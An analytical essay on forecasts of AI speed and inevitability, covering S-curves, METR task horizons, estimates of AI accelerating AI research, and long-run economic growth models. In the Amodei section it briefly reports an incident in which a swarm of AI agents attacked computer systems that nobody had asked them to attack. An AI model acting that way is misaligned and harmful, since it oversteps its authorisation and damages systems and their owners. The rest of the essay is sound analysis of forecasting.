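# Arguments about the speed and inevitability of transformative technology, and the history they draw on

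## What is claimed about speed, reach and inevitability

"Transformative technology" loosely means inventions that change how a whole society works, fights or communicates. The usual examples are printing, the steam engine, electricity and nuclear weapons. Many people who build or write about artificial intelligence (AI), and some who write about biotechnology, expect these fields to join the list soon and cite the older cases in support. Such arguments predate the computer. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. By 1909 he was predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) includes Adams's predictions in the prehistory of today's AI forecasts.

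### Three claims and the terms they need

Forecasts of transformative technology usually claim that the technology is advancing fast, that it will reach nearly every part of economic and social life, and that nobody can stop it. Forecasters often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported all three, but any of them can be true without the others.

A technology can spread quickly, reach widely or seem inevitable without doing all three. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the phone game Pokémon Go initially grew at least as fast as the chatbot ChatGPT. It remained a game, and nobody supposes that it was inevitable. Electricity reached nearly every industry and household, but this took decades, and its wide use does not settle whether people could have refused it. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall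 in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the smelting process that still supplies the world's aluminium. If both had failed, somebody else would probably have found it soon, but the process is used only to make aluminium.

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it keeps improving, finds uses across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. A single technology has several speeds, one for each stage of its development. Invention makes something possible, innovation turns it into a usable product, and diffusion spreads it through firms and households. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an AI example of each: the large language model is the invention, a code editor built on it is the innovation, and diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps.

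One stage can lag far behind another. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to ChatGPT in 2024. Hundreds of millions of people could have used them, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users did so on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. Use rose sharply only when OpenAI redesigned the product with GPT-5, which switches between models automatically.

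The inevitability claim has a strong form, that someone will develop the technology whatever people decide, and a weak form, that people can delay it but not prevent it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate entire jobs, assert both within a few lines of *The future of AI is already written*. They expect much the same inventions to arrive "in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses, but allow that bans may slow the process.

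The difference between the two forms matters in practice because a regulator may want only a few years' delay. The weak form is also much harder to refute. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it. Barnett and colleagues answer that one generation is too short a time to tell. That may be so, but any technology that has not been developed can be called delayed unless the claim includes a date.

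Technological determinism is the broader view that technology develops by its own logic and largely dictates how society changes. A person can accept that a technology's development is unavoidable and still deny that its consequences are. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took this position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he wrote that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because powerful market forces drive it, but that its risks "are not predetermined".

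### Who predicts what

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked at Google, expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse in the mid-2040s. He starts from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and generalises it into a law of accelerating returns that he traces back to the chemistry of the early universe. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the outcome our "destiny". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also reasoned from Moore's Law in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", and described the future it would bring as "unstoppable".

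Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division. His book *The Coming Wave* (2023) also begins from the growth of computer hardware and predicts runaway progress that will be almost impossible to control. Fisher and Severini complain that he sometimes treats this growth as simply a property of technology and elsewhere attributes it to demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. The difference matters because, if incentives drive the growth, people who can change those incentives can alter its course.

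Barnett and colleagues describe the economic incentives as "unavoidable" and say that nobody chose them, just as nobody chose physical constraints. They predict that machines will eventually do virtually every human job. Their main precedent is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite international efforts to limit them. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, agrees that money steers technology. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that regulations shape market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others, and that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". Much of the disagreement over inevitability is about whether incentives are fixed or made by people.

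Amodei is harder to classify because his emphasis has changed. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". It suggested that powerful AI was perhaps one or two years away, though possibly much further, where powerful AI means systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compared AI's likely effect on policy with that of nuclear weapons on geopolitics and of the Industrial Revolution on economic and social life. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging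 Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

This is broadly consistent with the weak inevitability claim, although it looks like a reversal. Amodei does not propose halting progress, which he writes "will still seem fast". In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The difficulty he sees is in coordination. Anthropic can admit outside evaluators on its own, but limits on the pace of progress need agreement among companies and then among governments. Karpf reports that Altman responded favourably to the proposal, which seems at odds with the description "unstoppable". By November, Amodei (2026) was stressing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the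 risks depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) accepts that AI will have a wide reach, classing it with electricity and the internet, but expects its transformative effects to take decades and rejects technological determinism outright. Their later guide expects slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because the obstacles lie in habits, organisations and law, though readers often take the essay to predict that AI will stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with AI's boosters that the technology "is not going away", so they too rule out one kind of refusal.

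They name a condition under which they could be wrong. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Two months later, Amodei reported that this was starting to happen across the industry. His report seriously challenges their forecast but does not refute it. They reply that a system cannot remove a legal or organisational bottleneck by improving its own design.

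### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini sort the wider debate into two camps. Transformationalists hold that continued development of AI will profoundly change society, usually through artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. Sceptics doubt that AI can or will change society this much. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, which describe how far someone is willing to commit on an uncertain matter, not how large an effect they expect.

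Strong transformationalists treat the outcome as certain. Fisher and Severini count Kurzweil, Altman and Suleyman among them, along with the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable but called the means of reaching it unpredictable and unimportant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak transformationalist, thinks a radical change is likely if present trends continue and if superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human, is technically feasible. He grants that neither condition is guaranteed.

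Weak sceptics also extrapolate from historical trends, but they fit different curves. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for instance, fits long historical trends as Kurzweil does, but thinks the data trace an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Strong sceptics decline to make long-range forecasts. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thinks such forecasts of technology have little meaning or deserve low priority, and the economist Daron Acemoglu confined his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. The typology is therefore lopsided, because strong sceptics do not counter the strong transformationalists' confident forecast with one of their own. They are sure only that nobody can know what will happen.

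Fisher and Severini identify three questions that divide the camps. The first is whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether anyone could recognise it. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that intelligence depends on features of biology that machines lack. Bostrom replies that transistors work tens of millions of times faster than neurons, so a machine that reproduced what neurons do would far surpass biological minds. This question now matters less for speed and reach than it did when Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. Amodei notes that within four years, models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading AI companies' software. Those companies did not have to settle what understanding is before they used the models.

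The second question is what period a prediction can cover. Kurzweil's curve starts near the Big Bang, while Acemoglu's estimate covers one decade. People working at such different scales share almost no method for correcting each other.

The third is what shape progress takes. Fisher and Severini compare the growth of bottlenecks (B), the problems that hold up further progress, with the growth of innovations (I) that overcome them. If B > I, each advance takes more effort than the one before and progress stagnates. If B = I, progress is steady. If B < I, each innovation makes the next one easier and progress accelerates, which is the path that Kurzweil's argument requires. The scheme classifies expectations but has no predictive power until somebody measures B and I. Fitting curves to past data does not solve this problem. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected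 adoption to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini conclude that answers to these questions cannot be scientifically proven, and that the dispute is more about history and philosophy than the technology. They are right that certainty is unavailable, but they go too far if they mean that evidence is irrelevant. Adoption rates and the pace of AI research are measurable, and people in both camps should revise their views if either goes against them. The typology also has no good place for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and think people can steer it, because "transformationalist" combines a claim about reach with a claim about speed and, in its strong form, inevitability.

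They observe that anyone who believes AGI is coming whatever they do has a reason to build it first, and that if enough powerful competitors believe this, their race may bring AGI about. Amodei has made the same point about pessimism, calling the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

### When a historical comparison counts as evidence

Nearly all these writers refer to history, though not always as evidence. Amodei mentions nuclear weapons to convey how large a change he expects. His evidence for the speed of that change is the "scaling laws" by which AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and training. A historical comparison offered as evidence has to meet two conditions.

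One condition for a sound comparison is that the cases be alike in whatever caused the outcome. A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix, and people cite it as proof that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the other services had reasons to grow slowly. Social networks are of little use until one's friends join, Spotify at first admitted users by invitation only, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. ChatGPT faced none of these obstacles because it was free and useful on the first day, so the chart is poor evidence that the ordinary barriers to diffusion have weakened.

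*AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. The post *AI is not normal technology* objects that this comparison slides from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies". The objection is logically valid, since different causes can produce the same slow start. The comparison therefore depends on a claim about causes: institutions and habits slowed earlier technologies, and they still exist. But *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that one earlier cause of delay has gone. A household that wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers and connections to become affordable, while a new AI capability reaches its users immediately. Technologies that spread slowly because equipment was expensive or scarce are therefore poor guides to how fast software will spread.

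A historical comparison can also hold for one outcome and fail for another. The Industrial Revolution may well be a fair guide to how long firms take to reorganise, but it is a worse guide to what happens to workers. As *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out, people could move to work that needed brains when machines replaced muscle, but it is unclear what work they would move to when machines replace brains.

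The other condition is that nobody has chosen the cases by their outcomes. To show that control fails, Barnett and colleagues cite the licensing and censorship of the printing press by Catholic monarchies, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. These cases are on the list because control failed, so they cannot show how often it fails. Barnett and colleagues also discuss two exceptions. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could replace it, and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. Both explanations are plausible, and the one about substitutes gives a cause that others can check, but each was made after the outcome was known and covers only one exception. A fair test would first list the technologies that offered a large, quick and irreplaceable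 advantage, and only then look up what happened to them. In all three failures, the technology already existed when governments moved against it, so these cases are evidence about whether a state can contain a working technology, and much weaker evidence about whether people can decline to invent one.

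## Extrapolating trends in computing and AI

A trend line is harder to bias than a list of historical cases, because it has to include the uneventful years as well as the dramatic ones. But the forecaster still chooses what to measure and how far to extend the line. Henry Adams chose to measure coal, and later, as Fisher and Severini recount, he extended his law of acceleration from technology to "Thought", which he believed advanced as regularly as a body obeying the laws of motion.

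Adams's "straight line to infinity" by 2025 is possible only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. Something that doubles every ten years is about a thousand times larger after a century and still finite after a million years. But if the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. No physical quantity can do this, so anyone who extrapolates such a curve to its end date has in effect predicted that the trend will break before then.

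The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly used the word "singularity" for such a point in a conversation that a colleague published in 1958. Vernor Vinge developed the idea into an argument in a 1993 paper for NASA, naming three mechanisms that would carry humanity past that point: the constant acceleration of technology, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and competition. Vinge thought superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would do anything to build them first.

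These mechanisms need different kinds of evidence. Measurements can show whether technology is accelerating. An intelligence explosion depends on whether better AI speeds up AI research enough for the improvement to sustain itself. Nobody could test this in 1993, and researchers have only now begun to measure it. Competition is a matter of human behaviour, so a chart of progress in computer chips cannot settle questions about it.

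### How S-curves could add up to an exponential

Ray Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially for ever. His law of accelerating returns concerns the succession of technologies, and following it takes two formulas. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt)

Here x₀ is the starting level and r the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r, everywhere on the curve. Logistic growth, the usual form of S-curve, has a ceiling K:

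x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The curve reaches half its ceiling at time t₀. Its percentage growth rate is r(1 − x/K), which falls as x approaches K. Near the start, x/K is almost zero and the curve grows at nearly the full rate r, like an exponential. It is still growing at 90% of r when it reaches 10% of the ceiling, and the rate doesn't fall to half of r until the curve reaches half the ceiling.

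Suppose a technology's performance initially doubles every year. It would take 3.32 years to rise from 1% to 10% of a level K on an exponential curve, and 3.46 years on a logistic curve with the same initial rate and a ceiling of K. Ordinary measurement error could easily hide this difference of about seven weeks, so a forecaster cannot tell from early data which curve the technology is on. Over the next 6.3 years, however, the logistic curve rises to 90% of its ceiling, while the exponential climbs to eight times that ceiling.

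Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. If each kind of hardware levels off at ten times the performance of the one before, and takes ten years to do so, the ceilings are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each S-curve is ten times as tall as the last and just as wide, so it is steeper, as Kurzweil says of the curves in his "cascade of S-curves". On a logarithmic scale, the cascade is a staircase with equal steps. Over many steps it approximates a straight line, which on that scale represents exponential growth.

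The exponential trend comes from successive technologies arriving at even intervals. If they took 10, 20 and then 40 years, growth would slow down, even if each technology still followed an S-curve. If they took 10, 5 and then 2.5 years, and so on, growth would become vertical within twenty years, as in Adams's forecast. The logistic formula doesn't determine when the next technology will arrive or how much better it will be. Kurzweil's long record of past arrivals is real evidence, but keeping new ones evenly spaced may take ever more research effort. The same caution applies to forecasts that extend falling costs in biology.

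### The sceptics' ceilings

Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's best-known book, thinks Kurzweil mistook the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets a natural limit, as an animal population does when it runs out of food. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. If so, Kurzweil accepts that there is a ceiling, and they are arguing about its height and date, which are the hardest things to estimate from early data.

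In 2005, Modis, who by his own reckoning has fitted more logistic curves than anyone else in history, fitted one to internet adoption and put the ceiling at 72%. Adoption in the United States is now roughly 92%. This should have been an easy case, since adoption cannot exceed 100%. Modis had called his figure notional and warned that later data could change the curve. He also could not have allowed for smartphones, which gave people a new reason and a new way to go online. He was right that adoption would slow as it neared a limit, but he got the limit wrong, and that was the useful part of the forecast.

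### Asking experts instead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and tried to avoid curve-fitting altogether. He relied instead on surveys of experts, which he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller, and concluded that machines would probably reach human level by mid-century and might become superintelligent soon afterwards.

Fisher and Severini point to a selection problem that Müller and Bostrom had acknowledged. People who think human-level AI is a serious prospect are more likely to answer questions about when it will come. Only 31% of those invited replied to the more recent survey, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised. Fisher and Severini also suspect that many respondents had been influenced by the singularity literature, in which case their answers partly repeat the extrapolations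 that Bostrom wanted to replace. This is plausible but unproven, since nobody asked the respondents how they had reached their dates.

Some experts in this field have recently underestimated the pace of progress, so they do not always forecast it too soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. A biased sample is a reason to distrust a survey's date, but it is not enough to determine how far to move the date, or to be confident about the direction.

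### The length of tasks AI can do

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR gives AI agents a large set of software tasks, measures or estimates how long human experts need for each, and fits a curve to the agents' successes and failures. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires an 80% chance of success.

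The 50% horizon has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year. Measuring task length also avoids the 100% ceiling on test scores, because a task can always be longer.

Human completion time, however, is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time added almost no difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase. A model's time horizon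 would therefore have risen sharply across this range with only a modest gain in ability. Outside the range, each tenfold increase adds close to the same difficulty, so this objection weakens as models move on to tasks of many hours.

Another problem is that few people have completed long tasks under test conditions. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks in its test set lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the top of the uncertainty range was still 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older set. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks.

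In the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and warned that progress is becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that called for judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

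Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The pace changed in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

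### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's November assessment of Anthropic comes closer than any of this to testing Vinge's intelligence explosion. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use between August 12 and October 29, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

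The published basis is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

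The shape of the trend is also uncertain, much as it is early in an S-curve. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump, at a model named Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. That reading is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. A one-off jump and a steeper slope imply very different forecasts for next year, and the evidence that distinguishes them came from inside the company.

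"Twice as fast" means twice as many AECI points per year, which need not mean twice as much useful work. An index point has no natural size, so rescaling the index could make the speed-up larger or smaller without changing any model's rank.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

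In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out that if the estimate is right, AI must be multiplying the researchers' own work by far more than two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

- Progress in AI comes from training compute and from better methods, which let developers get more out of the same compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. Had the two been contributing equally, methods would need to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
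- Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that research output grows with the square root of labour when experimental compute is fixed. Doubling or tripling output then takes four to nine times the labour.
- Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. This brings Cotra to a boost of about ten times today.

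Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. The match is suggestive, but self-reports are weak evidence, and the second step depends heavily on assuming that labour and compute are equally important. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) considers whether the speed-up will compound. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research fully much sooner than he had thought, but he considers an explosion afterwards only moderately more likely than before. For progress to compound, better AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research even when compute is scarce, and that research has to produce better AI. METR's findings most strengthen the case for the first step. They also count against the view that a shortage of experimental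 compute would prevent any large speed-up, since one has already happened. But the shortage could still limit progress later, and some improvements may appear only when developers train at a larger scale. Davidson calls an explosion "far from inevitable". A compute limit would be a ceiling of the sort Modis describes, which is hard to detect while growth is still well below it.

### What happens in ordinary research work

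OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks, rather than tests, without help. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

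The success rate doubled in seven months, but it cannot double twice more without passing 100%. Extending the two data points as an exponential gives 92% by May 2027, while a logistic curve through the same points with a ceiling of 100% gives 71%. Two points are too few for a serious forecast, but they show how much the result depends on the choice of curve. OpenAI itself cautioned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that overall progress would probably not keep up with its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

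Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the company figures to argue against the task-length trend. Naam compares the time horizons that benchmark scores imply with those the same models achieve on work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, extrapolating from benchmarks gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

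This is strong evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate what an employer can safely hand over today. It is weaker evidence about the rate of improvement. If real work always lagged benchmarks by a factor of 33, and both doubled every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind. Naam therefore also needs to show that the gap is widening, and reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. Four months is a short period for such a conclusion. Naam also considers the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible. If one in ten were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and the measured horizon would be much too short.

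### A ceiling that gave way

Some of the firmest predictions of a limit to AI progress concerned training data. Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that where nobody has good information about the desired outcome, models learn mostly from what people do in similar circumstances, and that "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance". That year, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned that models trained on their own output could degrade, a process known as model collapse. Together, these arguments seemed to rule out both human and model-generated data as sources of further progress.

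AI has since gone well beyond its human examples in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI, 2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before. The following month, a system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, announced the proof in a blog post, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

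A model can surpass its human examples when its answers can be checked against something other than those examples. For instance, it can try many proofs while a checker rejects the bad ones and training rewards the steps that worked. This removes the general limit that many readers took from the 2024 arguments, but Acemoglu's opening condition still applies. Where nobody can say reliably what a good outcome is, models still have mostly human judgments to learn from, and they still did badly on METR's judgment tasks. Whether this limit will last is unknown, and Modis's 72% is a reason to be wary of numerical forecasts about it.

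### The people behind the line

A well-measured trend shows the rate of improvement so far on the tasks that someone chose to measure. A given rise in AECI does not produce a fixed change in wages, output or the balance of military power, which depend partly on how people respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises scenarios of AI risk for extending current trends while taking present attitudes for granted. One model of self-improving AI that the paper cites assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, which leaves out strikes, elections, wars and laws.

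Jedlička expects such reactions to begin before the most powerful systems arrive, because people act on what they expect. For example, depositors who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička describes such mechanisms without estimating their strength, so the argument does not produce a better forecast than extrapolation. Even the direction of the effect is unclear, since the same expectation could lead one government to restrict AI and another to race to develop it.

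The trends also depend on people continuing to invest and experiment. Moore's Law held for decades because companies kept paying for new chip factories, and AI scores rise because companies keep buying computing power and running experiments. OpenAI wrote in September that people there still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and that the benefits of automated research do not make rapid self-improvement "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". OpenAI may well continue, under the competitive pressure that Vinge described, but extending its curve into 2027 means predicting the company's decisions as well as its technology.

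## The Industrial Revolution in the records of economic growth

Records of economic growth cover many centuries, while task lengths and test scores cover a few years of one industry. For most of history, people were hardly richer than their great-grandparents. Growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machines and factories that began in 18th-century Britain, and eventually became more than ten times as fast. Many people who expect AI to transform the economy argue that because growth has accelerated this much once, nobody should dismiss a forecast that it will do so again.

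The argument is mainly a reply to people who find forecasts of very fast growth unbelievable. Income per person in the United States grows by about 2% a year, so a forecast of 20% sounds absurd, but so would steady growth of 1% have sounded in the 1700s. In a column for VoxEU, an economics site, the historian E. A. Wrigley points out that the best-informed people of the time, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, firmly rejected the idea of prolonged growth. They had good reason to, because food, fibre and most fuel came from the land, and the supply of land was fixed. Their reasoning was sound until coal and machinery removed that limit. Today's sceptics may also be relying on a limit that AI will remove, although Smith's mistake is not evidence that they are.

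### How large the acceleration was

The British figures come from Clancy (2026), *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* Between 1252 and 1652, real output per person grew by about 0.07% a year. Growth then rose to about 1.02% a year by 1850, roughly fifteen times the earlier rate, and stayed there until 1913. The table compares these rates with recent American growth and a forecast of 20% a year, applying each rate over 63 years, the length of the period from 1850 to 1913.

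| | Growth per year | Time to double | Income after 63 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1252–1652 | 0.07% | 990 years | 1.05 |
| Britain, 1850–1913 | 1.02% | 68 years | 1.9 |
| United States, past 150 years | 2% | 35 years | 3.5 |
| Forecast of tenfold acceleration | 20% | 3.8 years | 97,000 |

Even ten years of 20% annual growth would make people six times as rich, which would have taken about 180 years at the Victorian rate. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise people to decide how much richer they expect to be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time, which already seems like a lot, requires growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

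The size of the past acceleration, measured as a ratio of growth rates, depends heavily on the starting rate. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* has growth rising from 0.01% a year to 0.1% around 1750, 1% around 1870 and 2% in modern times. On those figures, growth was a hundred times as fast by the late 19th century, compared with fifteen times in Clancy's account. The two pre-industrial rates differ by only 0.06 percentage points, far less than anyone can measure reliably for the Middle Ages. If growth before industry had been exactly zero, the ratio would be infinite, but nobody would take that as evidence that future growth will be infinite. The rise in percentage points is much more stable, at about one point on either account.

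### Models of very long-run growth

Some economists have built the acceleration into models that cover thousands or even millions of years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats world output as a combination of exponentials, one for each way of life. In the simpler version they are added together:

Y(t) = A₁e^(r₁t) + A₂e^(r₂t) + A₃e^(r₃t) + …

Y is world output, each A is the starting size of one mode and each r is its growth rate. A new mode starts tiny but grows faster, so it eventually overtakes the old one. A second version has three modes, hunting, farming and industry, which can replace or complement each other. In this version, farming replaced hunting but industry complemented farming, which made the Industrial Revolution a smoother transition than the one to farming.

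Each growth mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. From this Hanson infers that a new mode might appear within a century and double output in days, though he acknowledges that the inference is weak. By Halperin's figures, world output now doubles about every 35 years, and a hundredfold speedup would shorten that to about four months rather than days. The hundredfold ratio is also an average of only two transitions, since there have been three modes.

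Another family of models has no separate modes. The economist David Roodman has built a version that allows for random shocks, but the core is one equation:

dY/dt = aY^p

The left side is how much output grows per year, a is a constant, and p determines the shape of the curve. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. If the current growth rate is g, that date is 1 / ((p − 1)g) years away.

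AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts p between 1.5 and 1.75. With p at 1.5, an economy growing by 1% a year would reach infinite output in 200 years, and one growing by 3% would reach it in 67. The model has a poor record, since anyone who used it at almost any time between 1300 and 1950 would have expected infinite output in the late 20th century.

The usual explanation for that failure concerns population. Before industry, better ideas led to more food, more food to more people, and more people to more ideas. Then families became richer and began to have fewer children, which broke the loop, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether explosive growth, defined as growth of more than 30% a year in world output, could happen by 2100. Open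 Philanthropy, the funder that published the report, says in its summary that AI could restore the loop, because more ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

The loop offers a causal explanation for the equation, but there is little evidence that it drove ancient growth. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel found that the model may no longer predict runaway growth if its key parameter is estimated from more recent data. A single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the record about as well as a steady acceleration, and most figures for earlier periods are unreliable. Broadberry writes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that even the best-known set, by Angus Maddison, contains much "guesstimation" for the years before 1870. Growth may therefore look smooth in such data partly because the guesses are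 smooth.

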